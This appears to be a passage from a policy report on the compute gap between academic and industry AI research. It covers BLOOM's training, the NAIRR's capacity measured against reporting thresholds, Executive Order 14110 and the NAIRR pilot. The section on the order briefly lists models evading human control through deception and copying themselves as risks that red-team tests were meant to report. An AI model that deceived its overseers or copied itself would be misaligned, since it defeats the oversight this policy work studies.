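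Deep learning also made specialists and large datasets more valuable. According to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed, large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A department that lost its only deep learning expert would have published less no matter how many GPUs it had.

To connect the change to compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared it with OpenAI's estimate of the compute used for each year's best-known AI models. As that estimate rose, companies and top universities published more than expected, and universities ranked below 100 published less. But the estimate is a single figure for each year, the same for Google as for a small college, so anything else that rose over the same period, such as salaries, would have fitted about as well. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge in a footnote that the figure is a proxy and that not every organisation needed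 or had that much compute.

Their better evidence comes from the wording of abstracts at one AI conference. Authors at large technology companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often than those at lower-ranked universities, who wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. A shortage of compute could explain this difference, but so could researchers staying with the older methods they had trained in.

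### Comparing the hardware

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, and worked out the top speed of the hardware each team reported. Teams with an industry author had hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academics, while some of the others had about the same as a university group.

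The gap was far wider for the biggest models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute in their period. Academic labs built around 65 percent of these in the early 2010s, but only about 10 percent by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone built around 81 percent. Public supercomputers had not closed the gap. The largest GPT-3-type model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained on machines at Oak Ridge, and it used less than 1 percent as much compute as the largest industry model.

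Besiroglu and colleagues attributed this only partly to hardware. Training on hundreds of chips takes specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and many academics prefer problems that need less compute. They worried most about scrutiny, since academics who can't work with large models are poorly placed to criticise them. They wanted governments to steer public compute towards research that companies would neglect, including safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). Heim, who had proposed tiered access to both governments, was a co-author.

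### What researchers said they needed

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked AI researchers whether academics lacked compute. It published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller statistical account in *Resource Democratization*.

CSET drew up a list of 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution, then added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate of less than 2 percent if it contacted everyone on the list. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics and 29 percent from industry.

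Academics said they had spent much less than industry researchers on compute for their largest recent project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues trust the hours more than the spending because more people could answer the question about hours, academics often get discounts, and someone who uses a university machine may report spending nothing.

GPU-hours do not account for chip speed, and Gelles and colleagues mention that academics may be using slower chips. Based on figures in *$100K or 100 Days*, a later study by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), an A100 performs more than four times as many operations a second as an RTX 3090, a desktop chip popular with academics. Two projects with equal GPU-hours could therefore differ fourfold in compute. That is close to the fivefold difference Besiroglu and colleagues found at NeurIPS, so the two results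 may not conflict.

CSET also asked respondents what they would spend the extra money on first if their project's budget doubled. Some 52 percent chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth chose compute, and a similar share chose data. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which weakens the campaigners' claim that a research cloud would keep professors in universities.

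Still, 76 percent of them had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Academics who already used a great deal of compute were the most worried about future access.

Gelles and colleagues concluded from these answers that compute was the main constraint for only a small minority. Micah Musser, the 2023 report's lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

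### Would people priced out say so?

Researchers who lack the compute for large projects may stop considering them. One respondent told CSET that they would love to have more compute but added, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This person could honestly say that a lack of compute had never led to a rejected project. In the survey, 43 percent of respondents answered "never", but the results don't distinguish those who had all the compute they wanted from those who had long ago settled for less.

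The budget question has a similar problem. Suppose a group has four GPUs and its budget doubles. It could buy four more, which would speed up its current experiments but not enable it to train a leading model, or it could hire another researcher. Even someone who would love to train large models could reasonably choose the researcher. The answers show how people would spend a little more money, but the NAIRR Task Force was considering grants 625 times the size of an ordinary user's.

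CSET's survey could not have reached some of the academics who had lost most. CSET found academics through their papers in leading journals and conferences, where Ahmed and Wahed had found lower-ranked universities losing ground. The list left out anyone who had stopped publishing there before 2016, and anyone who had left for a company in search of compute might have answered as an industry researcher. The list was not confined to famous universities, though, since about a third of the university email domains that CSET checked belonged to institutions ranked below 200. Outsiders cannot easily investigate this further because research-ethics restrictions prevent the release of the raw responses, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the questionnaire and code.

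Gelles and colleagues recognised that self-selection might explain why heavy users worried most. They warned that if people who already use a lot of compute are the keenest to get more, they will be the first to apply for public machines, and a programme meant to narrow the gap could widen it. This is a reasonable concern about general calls for applications, but it leaves open whether light users were content with the compute they had or had given up on getting more.

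The survey is good evidence that compute was not the main obstacle to the research people were doing in 2022, but weak evidence about what they would have done with much more of it. A better test would be to give large amounts of compute to some researchers at random and see whether their work changed. UKRI's 2026 open access call chose partly by lottery among good proposals, so it could provide such a test if somebody followed up both the winners and the losers of the lottery.

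### Academic hardware since 2022

CSET ran its survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models soon became the focus of much of the field. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. The share of papers on these models rose from 2 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024.

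Academics wrote most of these papers, and the median paper used only four GPUs. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry papers in the number of GPUs or in their combined speed, although the papers that used the most hardware came mostly from companies. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage, and these used significantly more GPUs. Almost half dealt with running finished models. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so academics could enter the field by studying what companies had already built.

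These hardware figures are rough. Only about 17 percent of papers reported how many GPUs the team used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. They had both the published figure and the author's own for 140 papers. In 46 percent of these, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for unpublished experiments.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in April 2024 about the computing resources available to them. Fifty people from 35 institutions around the world replied, most of them doctoral students who had found the survey through social media or colleagues. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time. Some had to wait two or three days for access, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, a figure that includes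 people who chose the midpoint. The sample is small and dissatisfied people were probably more likely to reply, but the answers are consistent with the median paper's use of four GPUs.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how much good engineering could make up for a lack of chips. With ordinary settings, four A100s would need 41 days to train Pythia-1B, a small language model. The best combination of settings cut this to 18 days. That result partly supports the CSET respondents who wanted to hire programmers, but a version of the model about seven times as large would still take 170 days on the same four chips.

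Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to connect images with text, as an example of what the field loses when few groups can run such experiments. Researchers at first credited much of CLIP's success to a new training objective. It took until 2023 for more carefully controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

More compute does not guarantee better or more influential work. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the best-equipped fifth had 84 to 90 percent of the reported GPU power but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. On average, a paper with ten times the GPU power of another ranked 3.5 percentile points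 higher for citations within its topic and year.

Chen and colleagues could measure only the hardware reported in published papers, so their data omit experiments that nobody could afford to run and don't show that academics can do without compute. Some papers that appeared to need little compute also depended on enormous amounts of it. For example, a researcher who uses a company's model through an interface may report no GPUs, even though the company spent millions training the model.

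Universities have almost disappeared from the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, and universities working alone produced one. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or many citations, so the list is not a census and tends to favour models that need a lot of compute. Still, the selection would have to have changed a great deal to explain a drop to one.

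The studies mostly agree when typical projects are considered separately from the largest ones. A typical academic project uses about as many GPUs as a typical industry project, though the academic project's chips may be slower. Academics do not run the largest projects, in which companies build the models that everyone else then studies.

### Compute or money

If researchers would rather hire people, a government could give them cash instead of compute, an option Heim and Anderljung raised in their 2022 submission to the UK review. They suggested that the panel first ask how best to support academic AI research, and then whether compute was the answer.

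The case for giving researchers money rather than compute is that they know their own needs better than a central planner does, and can spend it on salaries, data or chips and change their minds later. CSET's respondents leaned towards money when asked which kinds of government help would be useful, with 325 choosing grants and 268 choosing compute. One explained that "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed". But researchers aren't always well informed about hardware either. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that two of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, at $60,000, would train Pythia-1B about as fast as a machine with four A100s, at $85,000. They did the work partly because academics had so little information of this kind.

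Heim and Anderljung listed several possible reasons to provide compute rather than cash. University purchasing rules may make compute hard to buy. A national body could negotiate lower prices than a single professor, and might save more by building its own machines. Academics may also prefer theoretical questions, in which case they would spend little of the cash on large experiments. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers know best, and it favours compute only if the government wants more large-scale research than academics would choose themselves.

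The evidence on price favours buying in bulk and sharing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. The first figure probably leaves out electricity and staff, but the ratio is within the range that Ho and colleagues had collected. A professor with a cash grant could also buy the server, but it would often stand idle, because academics tend to use GPUs heavily during an experiment and hardly at all between experiments. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) gives an expected, rather than measured, utilisation of below 30 percent for individually allocated machines. If that is roughly right, a shared machine as busy as Britain's ARCHER2, at 88 percent, would get about three times as much work out of each chip.

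It is less clear which of the two would do more for weaker universities. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the top tier of US research universities accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. These universities also employ a large share of the country's researchers, so the figures don't prove that the system favoured them. But they are consistent with Gelles and colleagues' warning about who comes forward.

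Demand for public compute is harder to judge. After two and a half years, the NAIRR pilot had supported about 900 research teams and educators, far short of the 150,000 users in the task force's plan. But the number supported depends on how much compute the pilot had to offer as well as on how many people wanted it.

Research funding is at least as unevenly spread as compute. Allen and Taufer found that research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of a 2025 survey, while departments in the bottom quarter barely gained. NSF's success rate for proposals fell from 26 to 19 percent in the 2025 financial year. A professor with a heavy teaching load and no office to help with applications may find a short form for GPU time much easier than a full grant proposal. A small compute allocation that staff can approve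 in two weeks could be more useful to her than the chance to compete for a grant.

The choice between providing compute and giving cash also affects oversight. An agency that provides compute has the usage records that tiered access needs, but if a professor spends a cash grant on a commercial cloud, the company holds those records. The agency could still attach conditions to the grant, but it would have to rely on the university to report large training runs, and it could not stop one by closing an account. Heim and Anderljung's proposal for tiered access applied only if the government set up a compute fund. If the panel had preferred cash, as many researchers did, the government would have had no fund to attach the tiers to.

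## How large a model public machines could train

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no university lab would train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US rule required developers to report. If they are right, a government can give academics compute and monitor the largest developers without the two policies conflicting, because they apply to projects of different sizes. The evidence mostly supports their claim for individual projects. In 2022, researchers used a French public supercomputer to train a model as large as GPT-3 with less than 0.5% of 10^26 operations. But the full NAIRR could have performed about twice 10^26 operations in a year, and each project would have stayed small only because the task force planned to share the machines among many people.

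### BLOOM

The French model, BLOOM, began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Requena worked for GENCI, the agency that provides France's research supercomputers, and Lavallée for the national centre that runs one of them, Jean Zay. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) in *BigScience*, the three discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs could do for AI, and soon settled on a language model of about 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They objected that companies trained existing models of that size privately, with no oversight from other researchers. Brundage and colleagues had made much the same case for academic compute in 2020.

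BigScience's founders applied for 5 million hours of computing time in February 2021, according to the project's *Short history*. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the grant was worth an estimated €3 million. The collaboration that formed around the grant grew to more than 1,200 registered participants, and the organisers could trace contributions from 365 of them.

BLOOM's final training run lasted from 11 March to 6 July 2022. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that it ran on 384 A100 GPUs and took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Another 32 GPUs were kept in reserve because one or two failed every week. CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* gives a much larger figure of 5 million hours, which matches the grant application and so probably describes the whole project.

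BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.9 × 10^23 operations. (Unless a source is named, this and later conversions into operations are this report's own arithmetic.) At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^24 operations during training, so they did useful work at about 32 percent of their peak. Le Scao and colleagues reached 50 percent in their fastest configuration. The difference probably comes from interruptions and from calculations that the software repeats to save memory.

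BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier with 175 billion parameters and trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters. Google announced PaLM while BLOOM was still training. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which implies 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than six times BLOOM's total. OpenAI was also training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and Epoch AI later estimated its total at about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 50 times BLOOM's. A large public grant had therefore paid for a model that matched the best of 2020, but the leading companies were well ahead by then.

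### Who decided on the release

BigScience had no legal entity and made decisions by consensus, but Hugging Face had more influence than other participants because it employed the project's managers and often supplied staff when a deadline was close. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, BigScience member yjernite described the release terms as the product of several conversations among participants. The French agencies influenced the project mainly at the start, when they approved a grant request that stressed openness, inclusion and responsibility. When the model came out, two ministers welcomed it in CNRS's announcement, although one of them, Sylvie Retailleau, added that such models still needed much more scientific study.

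Anyone could download BLOOM for free under a licence that prohibits 13 kinds of use. BigScience (2022) banned, among other things, breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm people, impersonating others, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Users must also disclose that text is machine-generated and pass the restrictions on to anyone who receives a modified version. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience drew partly on the EU's planned AI Act, which helps explain the licence's emphasis on discrimination and automated decisions. No clause mentions weapons or cyberattacks, though the ban on unlawful use would cover most of both.

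The licence is dated 19 May, seven weeks before training ended, so BigScience could not have based the restrictions on tests of the finished model. The licence would also be hard to enforce. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, and the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group that could not sue in its own name. At least one researcher who read the terms thought they threatened his field. He worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text to get past censors, which is impossible if the text must be labelled as machine-written.

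BigScience voluntarily wrote the kind of release policy that Heim and Anderljung wanted from the largest projects, but it released BLOOM's weights openly under legal conditions instead of offering access through an interface. This choice probably mattered little to safety, since Meta had already released weights for a model of similar size. BLOOM's hardware requirements also limited how much open release widened access. Heim and Anderljung pointed out that just running the model took more than 350 gigabytes of memory, which meant a server with a launch price of over $199,000.

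### The NAIRR in operations

The NAIRR Task Force set its capacity goal in node-hours and did not name a chip, so converting the goal into operations requires assuming a chip and the share of its peak speed that users achieve. If the NAIRR had used A100s at the 32 percent of peak achieved in training BLOOM, each GPU would have performed about 100 trillion useful operations a second. The goal for full operation was 140 to 180 million hours a year on four-GPU nodes, or 560 to 720 million GPU-hours. At that speed, this comes to 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^26 operations a year.

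The result changes about eightfold between the oldest and newest of three chips that the task force might have had in mind:

| Chip (year) | Peak, trillion operations a second | NAIRR total for a year | Number of GPT-3-sized runs | Share of the year's capacity for one run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.8–1.0 × 10^26 | 270–350 | 96–124% |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0–2.6 × 10^26 | 670–860 | 39–50% |
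| H100 (2022) | 989 | 6.4–8.2 × 10^26 | 2,100–2,700 | 12–16% |

Utilisation matters less. At 50 percent utilisation, the highest that BLOOM's engineers reached, the A100 total would rise to between 3 and 4 × 10^26. Students running short exercises, however, would achieve much less than 32 percent.

The plan contains one clue about the chip. The task force thought that the NAIRR at full capacity could serve 75,000 ordinary users and up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, which leaves 625,000 node-hours for each team. On V100s, that is 3.6 × 10^23 operations, just enough to train GPT-3 once. On A100s, it is 9 × 10^23, three times as much as GPT-3 needed. The larger allowance would also have been realistic, because a team has to run experiments before the final training run. Le Scao and colleagues estimated that BLOOM's final run caused only about 37 percent of the emissions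 from all the project's computing. The V100 would have been a poor choice for this work in any case. BigScience's test runs of a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s broke down repeatedly, and the team blamed a number format that it could avoid on the A100.

### How sharing keeps projects small

With A100s, a NAIRR user who received 1,000 node-hours could perform about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/200 of the computation used to train GPT-3 and 1/70,000 of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Each of the 120 large teams would have had less than 1/100 of the threshold with A100s, or about 1/35 with H100s. Every project in the plan would therefore have been far below the threshold, even though the NAIRR as a whole would have performed that many operations about every six months.

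A threshold of this kind applies to the training of one model, so the yearly total has no legal effect. Ignoring the total makes sense if the concern is what a single powerful model could do, because 150,000 small models do not add up to a large one. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a well-chosen threshold has the advantage of sparing academics and small companies. They estimate that renting enough H100s for 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming optimistic prices. At the plan's cost per node-hour, a large NAIRR team would have received compute worth about $1.5 million.

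The hardware would also have been divided. The task force wanted at least 18 providers and capped each award at $200 million, about 9 percent of the money for providers. A machine with 9 percent of the A100 capacity would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing else.

These limits came from allocation choices that the government could have made differently. Anthropic had suggested reserving about 30 percent of the NAIRR for academics who wanted to build industry-scale systems. With H100s, that share would provide 1.9 to 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year. One project that received all of it could pass the threshold if the machines were close enough together to train a single model. Under the final plan, the director could award 7 to 18 million node-hours without a separate review. On A100s, 7 million node-hours is enough for 10^25 operations, the level at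 which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The task force also wanted at least one machine that could train models with 1 trillion parameters, but the compute this takes depends on how much text is used. Training such a model on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models, and BigScience trained BLOOM on an extra 25 billion tokens as a result. The finding is usually read as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than the reporting threshold, so a team that trained one on the public machine would have had to report to the government as a large company would.

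### Danger below the threshold

Even small public projects may eventually pose risks, because the same money buys more operations as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years for the GPUs used in machine learning. At that pace, $1.5 million would not buy 10^26 operations until more than a decade after 2024, so cheaper hardware alone would bring small projects to the threshold only slowly.

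Better algorithms could have a larger effect. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a large NAIRR team with A100s could, after a little over four years, match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of that period. The team would still have used only 9 × 10^23 operations, so it would have nothing to report. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a reason to lower thresholds over time, but they also see a reason to raise them, because cheaper compute brings smaller developers within the rules. A regulator would have to decide which reason mattered more. Lowering the threshold would take away some of the protection it was supposed to give academics.

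Fine-tuning is a more immediate problem, since a researcher who adapts an existing model benefits from all the compute already used to train it. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions better by training the finished model on up to 13 billion more tokens, but performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion. Training BLOOM on one billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, which is within the 1.4 × 10^21 available to an ordinary NAIRR user with A100s. The same allocation could have covered only about a 270th of BLOOM's original training.

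Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute of the original training run, while improvements made after that run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the count, because people adapt the same model repeatedly and reporting every version would be a heavy burden for little benefit. To address the added risk, they would have evaluators fine-tune models during testing, but only models above the threshold would be tested this way. Leaving fine-tuning out is reasonable for a national reporting rule, but a public facility could more easily ask about it, since applicants already have to describe their projects. Asking which model they plan to modify would probably be more informative than asking how many hours they want.

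Some specialised models are dangerous at any size. In a drug-discovery case cited by Heim and Anderljung, scientists had their system look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, and it found several it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. No threshold near 10^26 would apply to work like this. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are for general-purpose models and that other rules should cover the rest. That is fair, but until someone writes those rules, the terms of a grant may be the only check on such a project.

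The same public machine can also run harmless specialised projects of a similar size. According to GENCI, the diagnostics company Owkin trained models of tissue images on Jean Zay with more than 64 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100. At BLOOM's utilisation, 64 H100s would need about 155 years to perform 10^26 operations. Reviewers could distinguish Owkin's work from a search for toxins by reading the two applications, but not by counting operations.

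### Public machines in 2026

France has since added H100s to Jean Zay, an extension that CNRS called a step towards sovereign AI. But the language models that researchers train there have mostly become smaller. *CroissantLLM* (2024) describes a French-English model that used 123,000 A100-hours including experiments, or about 4 × 10^22 operations at BLOOM's utilisation. The researchers deliberately trained a small model for longer than was efficient, so that it could run on an ordinary processor or a phone. Lucie, the subject of *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), has 7 billion parameters and would have needed more than 9 trillion tokens to match BLOOM's total operations.

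The largest public machines can support far larger training runs than BLOOM's. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GH200 chips, each with a GPU about as fast as an H100. At 32 percent of peak, it could repeat BLOOM's final run in under three days and perform 10^26 operations in about 22 months. JUPITER, a European supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 of the same chips and could perform 10^26 operations in five months. No operator is likely to give a single project a national machine for that long. The largest grant in UKRI's 2026 open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would provide 1.6 × 10^24 operations on Isambard-AI, which is four times the compute of BLOOM's final run and about a sixtieth of the 10^26 threshold.

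If better algorithms let companies build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a reporting threshold at that level will miss those models, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover more of them. But Isambard-AI could perform 10^25 operations in a little over two months and JUPITER in about 15 days, and Heim and Koessler estimate that renting that much compute costs only about $7 million. If regulators lower the threshold to cover more efficient models, it will also start to cover projects that a public machine could realistically support.

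## The October 2023 executive order and the NAIRR pilot

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, and NSF to start a pilot version of the NAIRR. Both had a deadline of 90 days, but the order did not link them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the basis for the compulsory reports. The pilot continued, and in September 2026 NSF funded a centre to run the NAIRR for the long term, on a far smaller budget than the task force had wanted.

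### Reports on models, clusters and cloud customers

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out the reporting duties. They rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. They applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

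Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, these included the results of any tests the company had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or the model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 let Commerce collect this information but did not give it power to stop a training run or set a standard that a model had to pass.

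The order used amounts of compute as a provisional test, and Commerce could later replace the figures with its own:

| Duty | Who had to comply | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on models | Companies | More than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 on mainly biological sequence data |
| Report on clusters | Companies, individuals and any other organisation | A peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second |
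| Report on foreign customers | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | A foreign customer's training run above 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size |
| Identity checks | Foreign resellers of US cloud services | Any foreign person with an account |

A cluster at the threshold would need about 100,000 H100s, counted at the chip's usual speed for training. Running at full speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. At 32 percent of peak, the rate achieved in training BLOOM, it would take about 36 days. From the cluster reports, the government would therefore have known where the largest training runs could take place before anyone started one.

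The order's customer rules were narrower than the know-your-customer rule that Whittlestone and colleagues had proposed in Britain earlier that year. The rules relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers, so they covered only foreign customers. An American start-up could have rented the same cluster without any check by the cloud company, although the start-up would have had to report its own model.

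The identity checks for resellers, however, had no minimum size. Resellers would have had to record every foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. The checks would have covered far more people than the "handful of customers" Whittlestone and colleagues had expected.

### The instruction to start a pilot

Section 5.2 of the order, in the part on innovation and competition, required NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force" and bring together computing, data, models and training for researchers. Other agencies had 45 days to tell NSF what they could contribute. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and this one was subject to the funds that Congress had already provided.

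The order did not make access to the NAIRR depend on the reporting duties or give NSF any role in enforcing them. The closest provision required agencies to describe the "benefits and risks" of including each resource in the pilot, which concerned what the government offered, not what users did with it. Under the safety part of the order, NSF was also to help Commerce make test environments available to AI developers, but the order did not make the NAIRR one of them.

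The order did attach a safety condition to public money elsewhere. Section 4.4 required every agency that funds life-sciences research to make grant holders buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. The order could have given NSF a similar instruction for compute, such as requiring the largest projects to run the tests whose results companies had to report.

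No grant the task force had planned came near the general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold for biological models was only 10^23, and a large team using A100s under the plan could have performed nine times that many. Summit, which the Department of Energy kept running for the pilot, had only about 3.5 percent of the computing power at which a cluster had to be reported. But at the utilisation achieved in training BLOOM, it could perform 10^23 operations in about a day.

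Even so, a university team that trained a biological model of this size on a public machine might not have had to report it. The order named only companies in its duty to report models, although its duty to report clusters covered any organisation, and Commerce could have read "companies" literally. The terms of a NAIRR grant could easily have required the team to report the model.

The order also did not address the tension between spreading compute and overseeing it. It named computing power among the assets that dominant firms might use to disadvantage competitors, and it told agencies to deal with concentrated control of such inputs. But the order's reporting duties were practical partly because so few organisations owned clusters of the relevant size, and the pilot was not going to change that because it used existing machines.

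### Partners and projects

NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, which NSF lists in *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Some contributed computing time, and others contributed models, datasets or software. The government mostly contributed time on supercomputers that NSF and the Department of Energy already had.

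According to Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, a University of Michigan project used Nvidia's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's resources through the pilot to look for new energy-storage materials. Without the pilot, the researchers would have had to negotiate or pay for each of these separately. The arrangement also made a public programme dependent on what companies chose to give.

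NSF divided the pilot into four parts. NAIRR Open and NAIRR Secure followed the task force's two zones. NAIRR Software was meant to make the partners' tools work together, and NAIRR Classroom served teachers and students.

The pilot prioritized AI safety early, which the task force's plan had not done. The first open call offered time on a few government machines and focused on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI research", as Stanford Research Computing told its users. Researchers had until 1 March 2024 to apply for the first round, according to an NSF bulletin. Katie Antypas, who led NSF's office for research computing, expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Stands Up AI Research Pilot to Democratize AI*. A broader call followed in the spring.

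Two months earlier, Britain had given a government safety institute priority on its new machines. NSF instead gave priority to safety research as a subject, so academics could pursue their own questions about it. This fits Brundage and colleagues' 2020 argument for independent testing. But it differs from tiered access, because favouring people who study safety places no extra duty on someone who trains a powerful model for another purpose.

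"Trustworthy AI" is also a broad label. One University of Utah project that Bates describes tested whether language models stay accurate and reliable after engineers compress them to run on cheaper hardware. That work is useful, but it is very different from testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

By October 2024 the pilot had made more than 150 awards through a competitive process. Most of the examples Bates gives are applied science or teaching. They include making science videos accessible to deaf students and introducing undergraduates to machine learning at Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own. AI safety and deepfake detection appear in a longer list of topics. NSF probably chose Bates's examples to appeal to a wide public, so they are a poor guide to how it divided the computing time.

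David Baker's group at the University of Washington received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train AI on the interactions between antibodies and other proteins. Even if each hour covered four A100s, the award would come to about 7 × 10^21 operations at the utilisation achieved in training BLOOM, or 7 percent of the order's threshold for biological models.

### The CREATE AI Act

The pilot was supposed to last two years, and an executive order could not guarantee anything beyond that. Members of both parties had introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to establish the NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September 2024 with eight other AI bills, according to Axios (2024), but Congress did not pass it before the session ended.

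Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new version of the bill on 26 March 2025. The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) keeps much of the task force's structure, including a steering committee, an office at NSF and an outside operator. It also comes closer to the governance researchers' proposals than the task force's plan did.

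The bill would require the NAIRR, subject to funding, to offer an interface "providing structured access to artificial intelligence models". Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane had asked for this in 2022, but the task force had left it out. The bill does not oblige any company to put its models on the interface, so the hardest part of their proposal would still depend on companies volunteering their models. One of the NAIRR's four legal purposes would be to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems used in the United States.

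The NSF office would also have to set requirements, review applications and audit research on the safety and security of AI systems developed with NAIRR resources. It would have to give a "significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness, and consider these projects first when demand exceeded supply.

These provisions are weaker than they look. The bill does not define a significant percentage, and its list of favoured topics ends with any others that show a project to be "in the public interest", which could describe almost any medical or environmental project. Depending on how much it cared about AI safety, an administration could use the clause to reserve a large share of the machines for safety research or satisfy it with cancer research instead.

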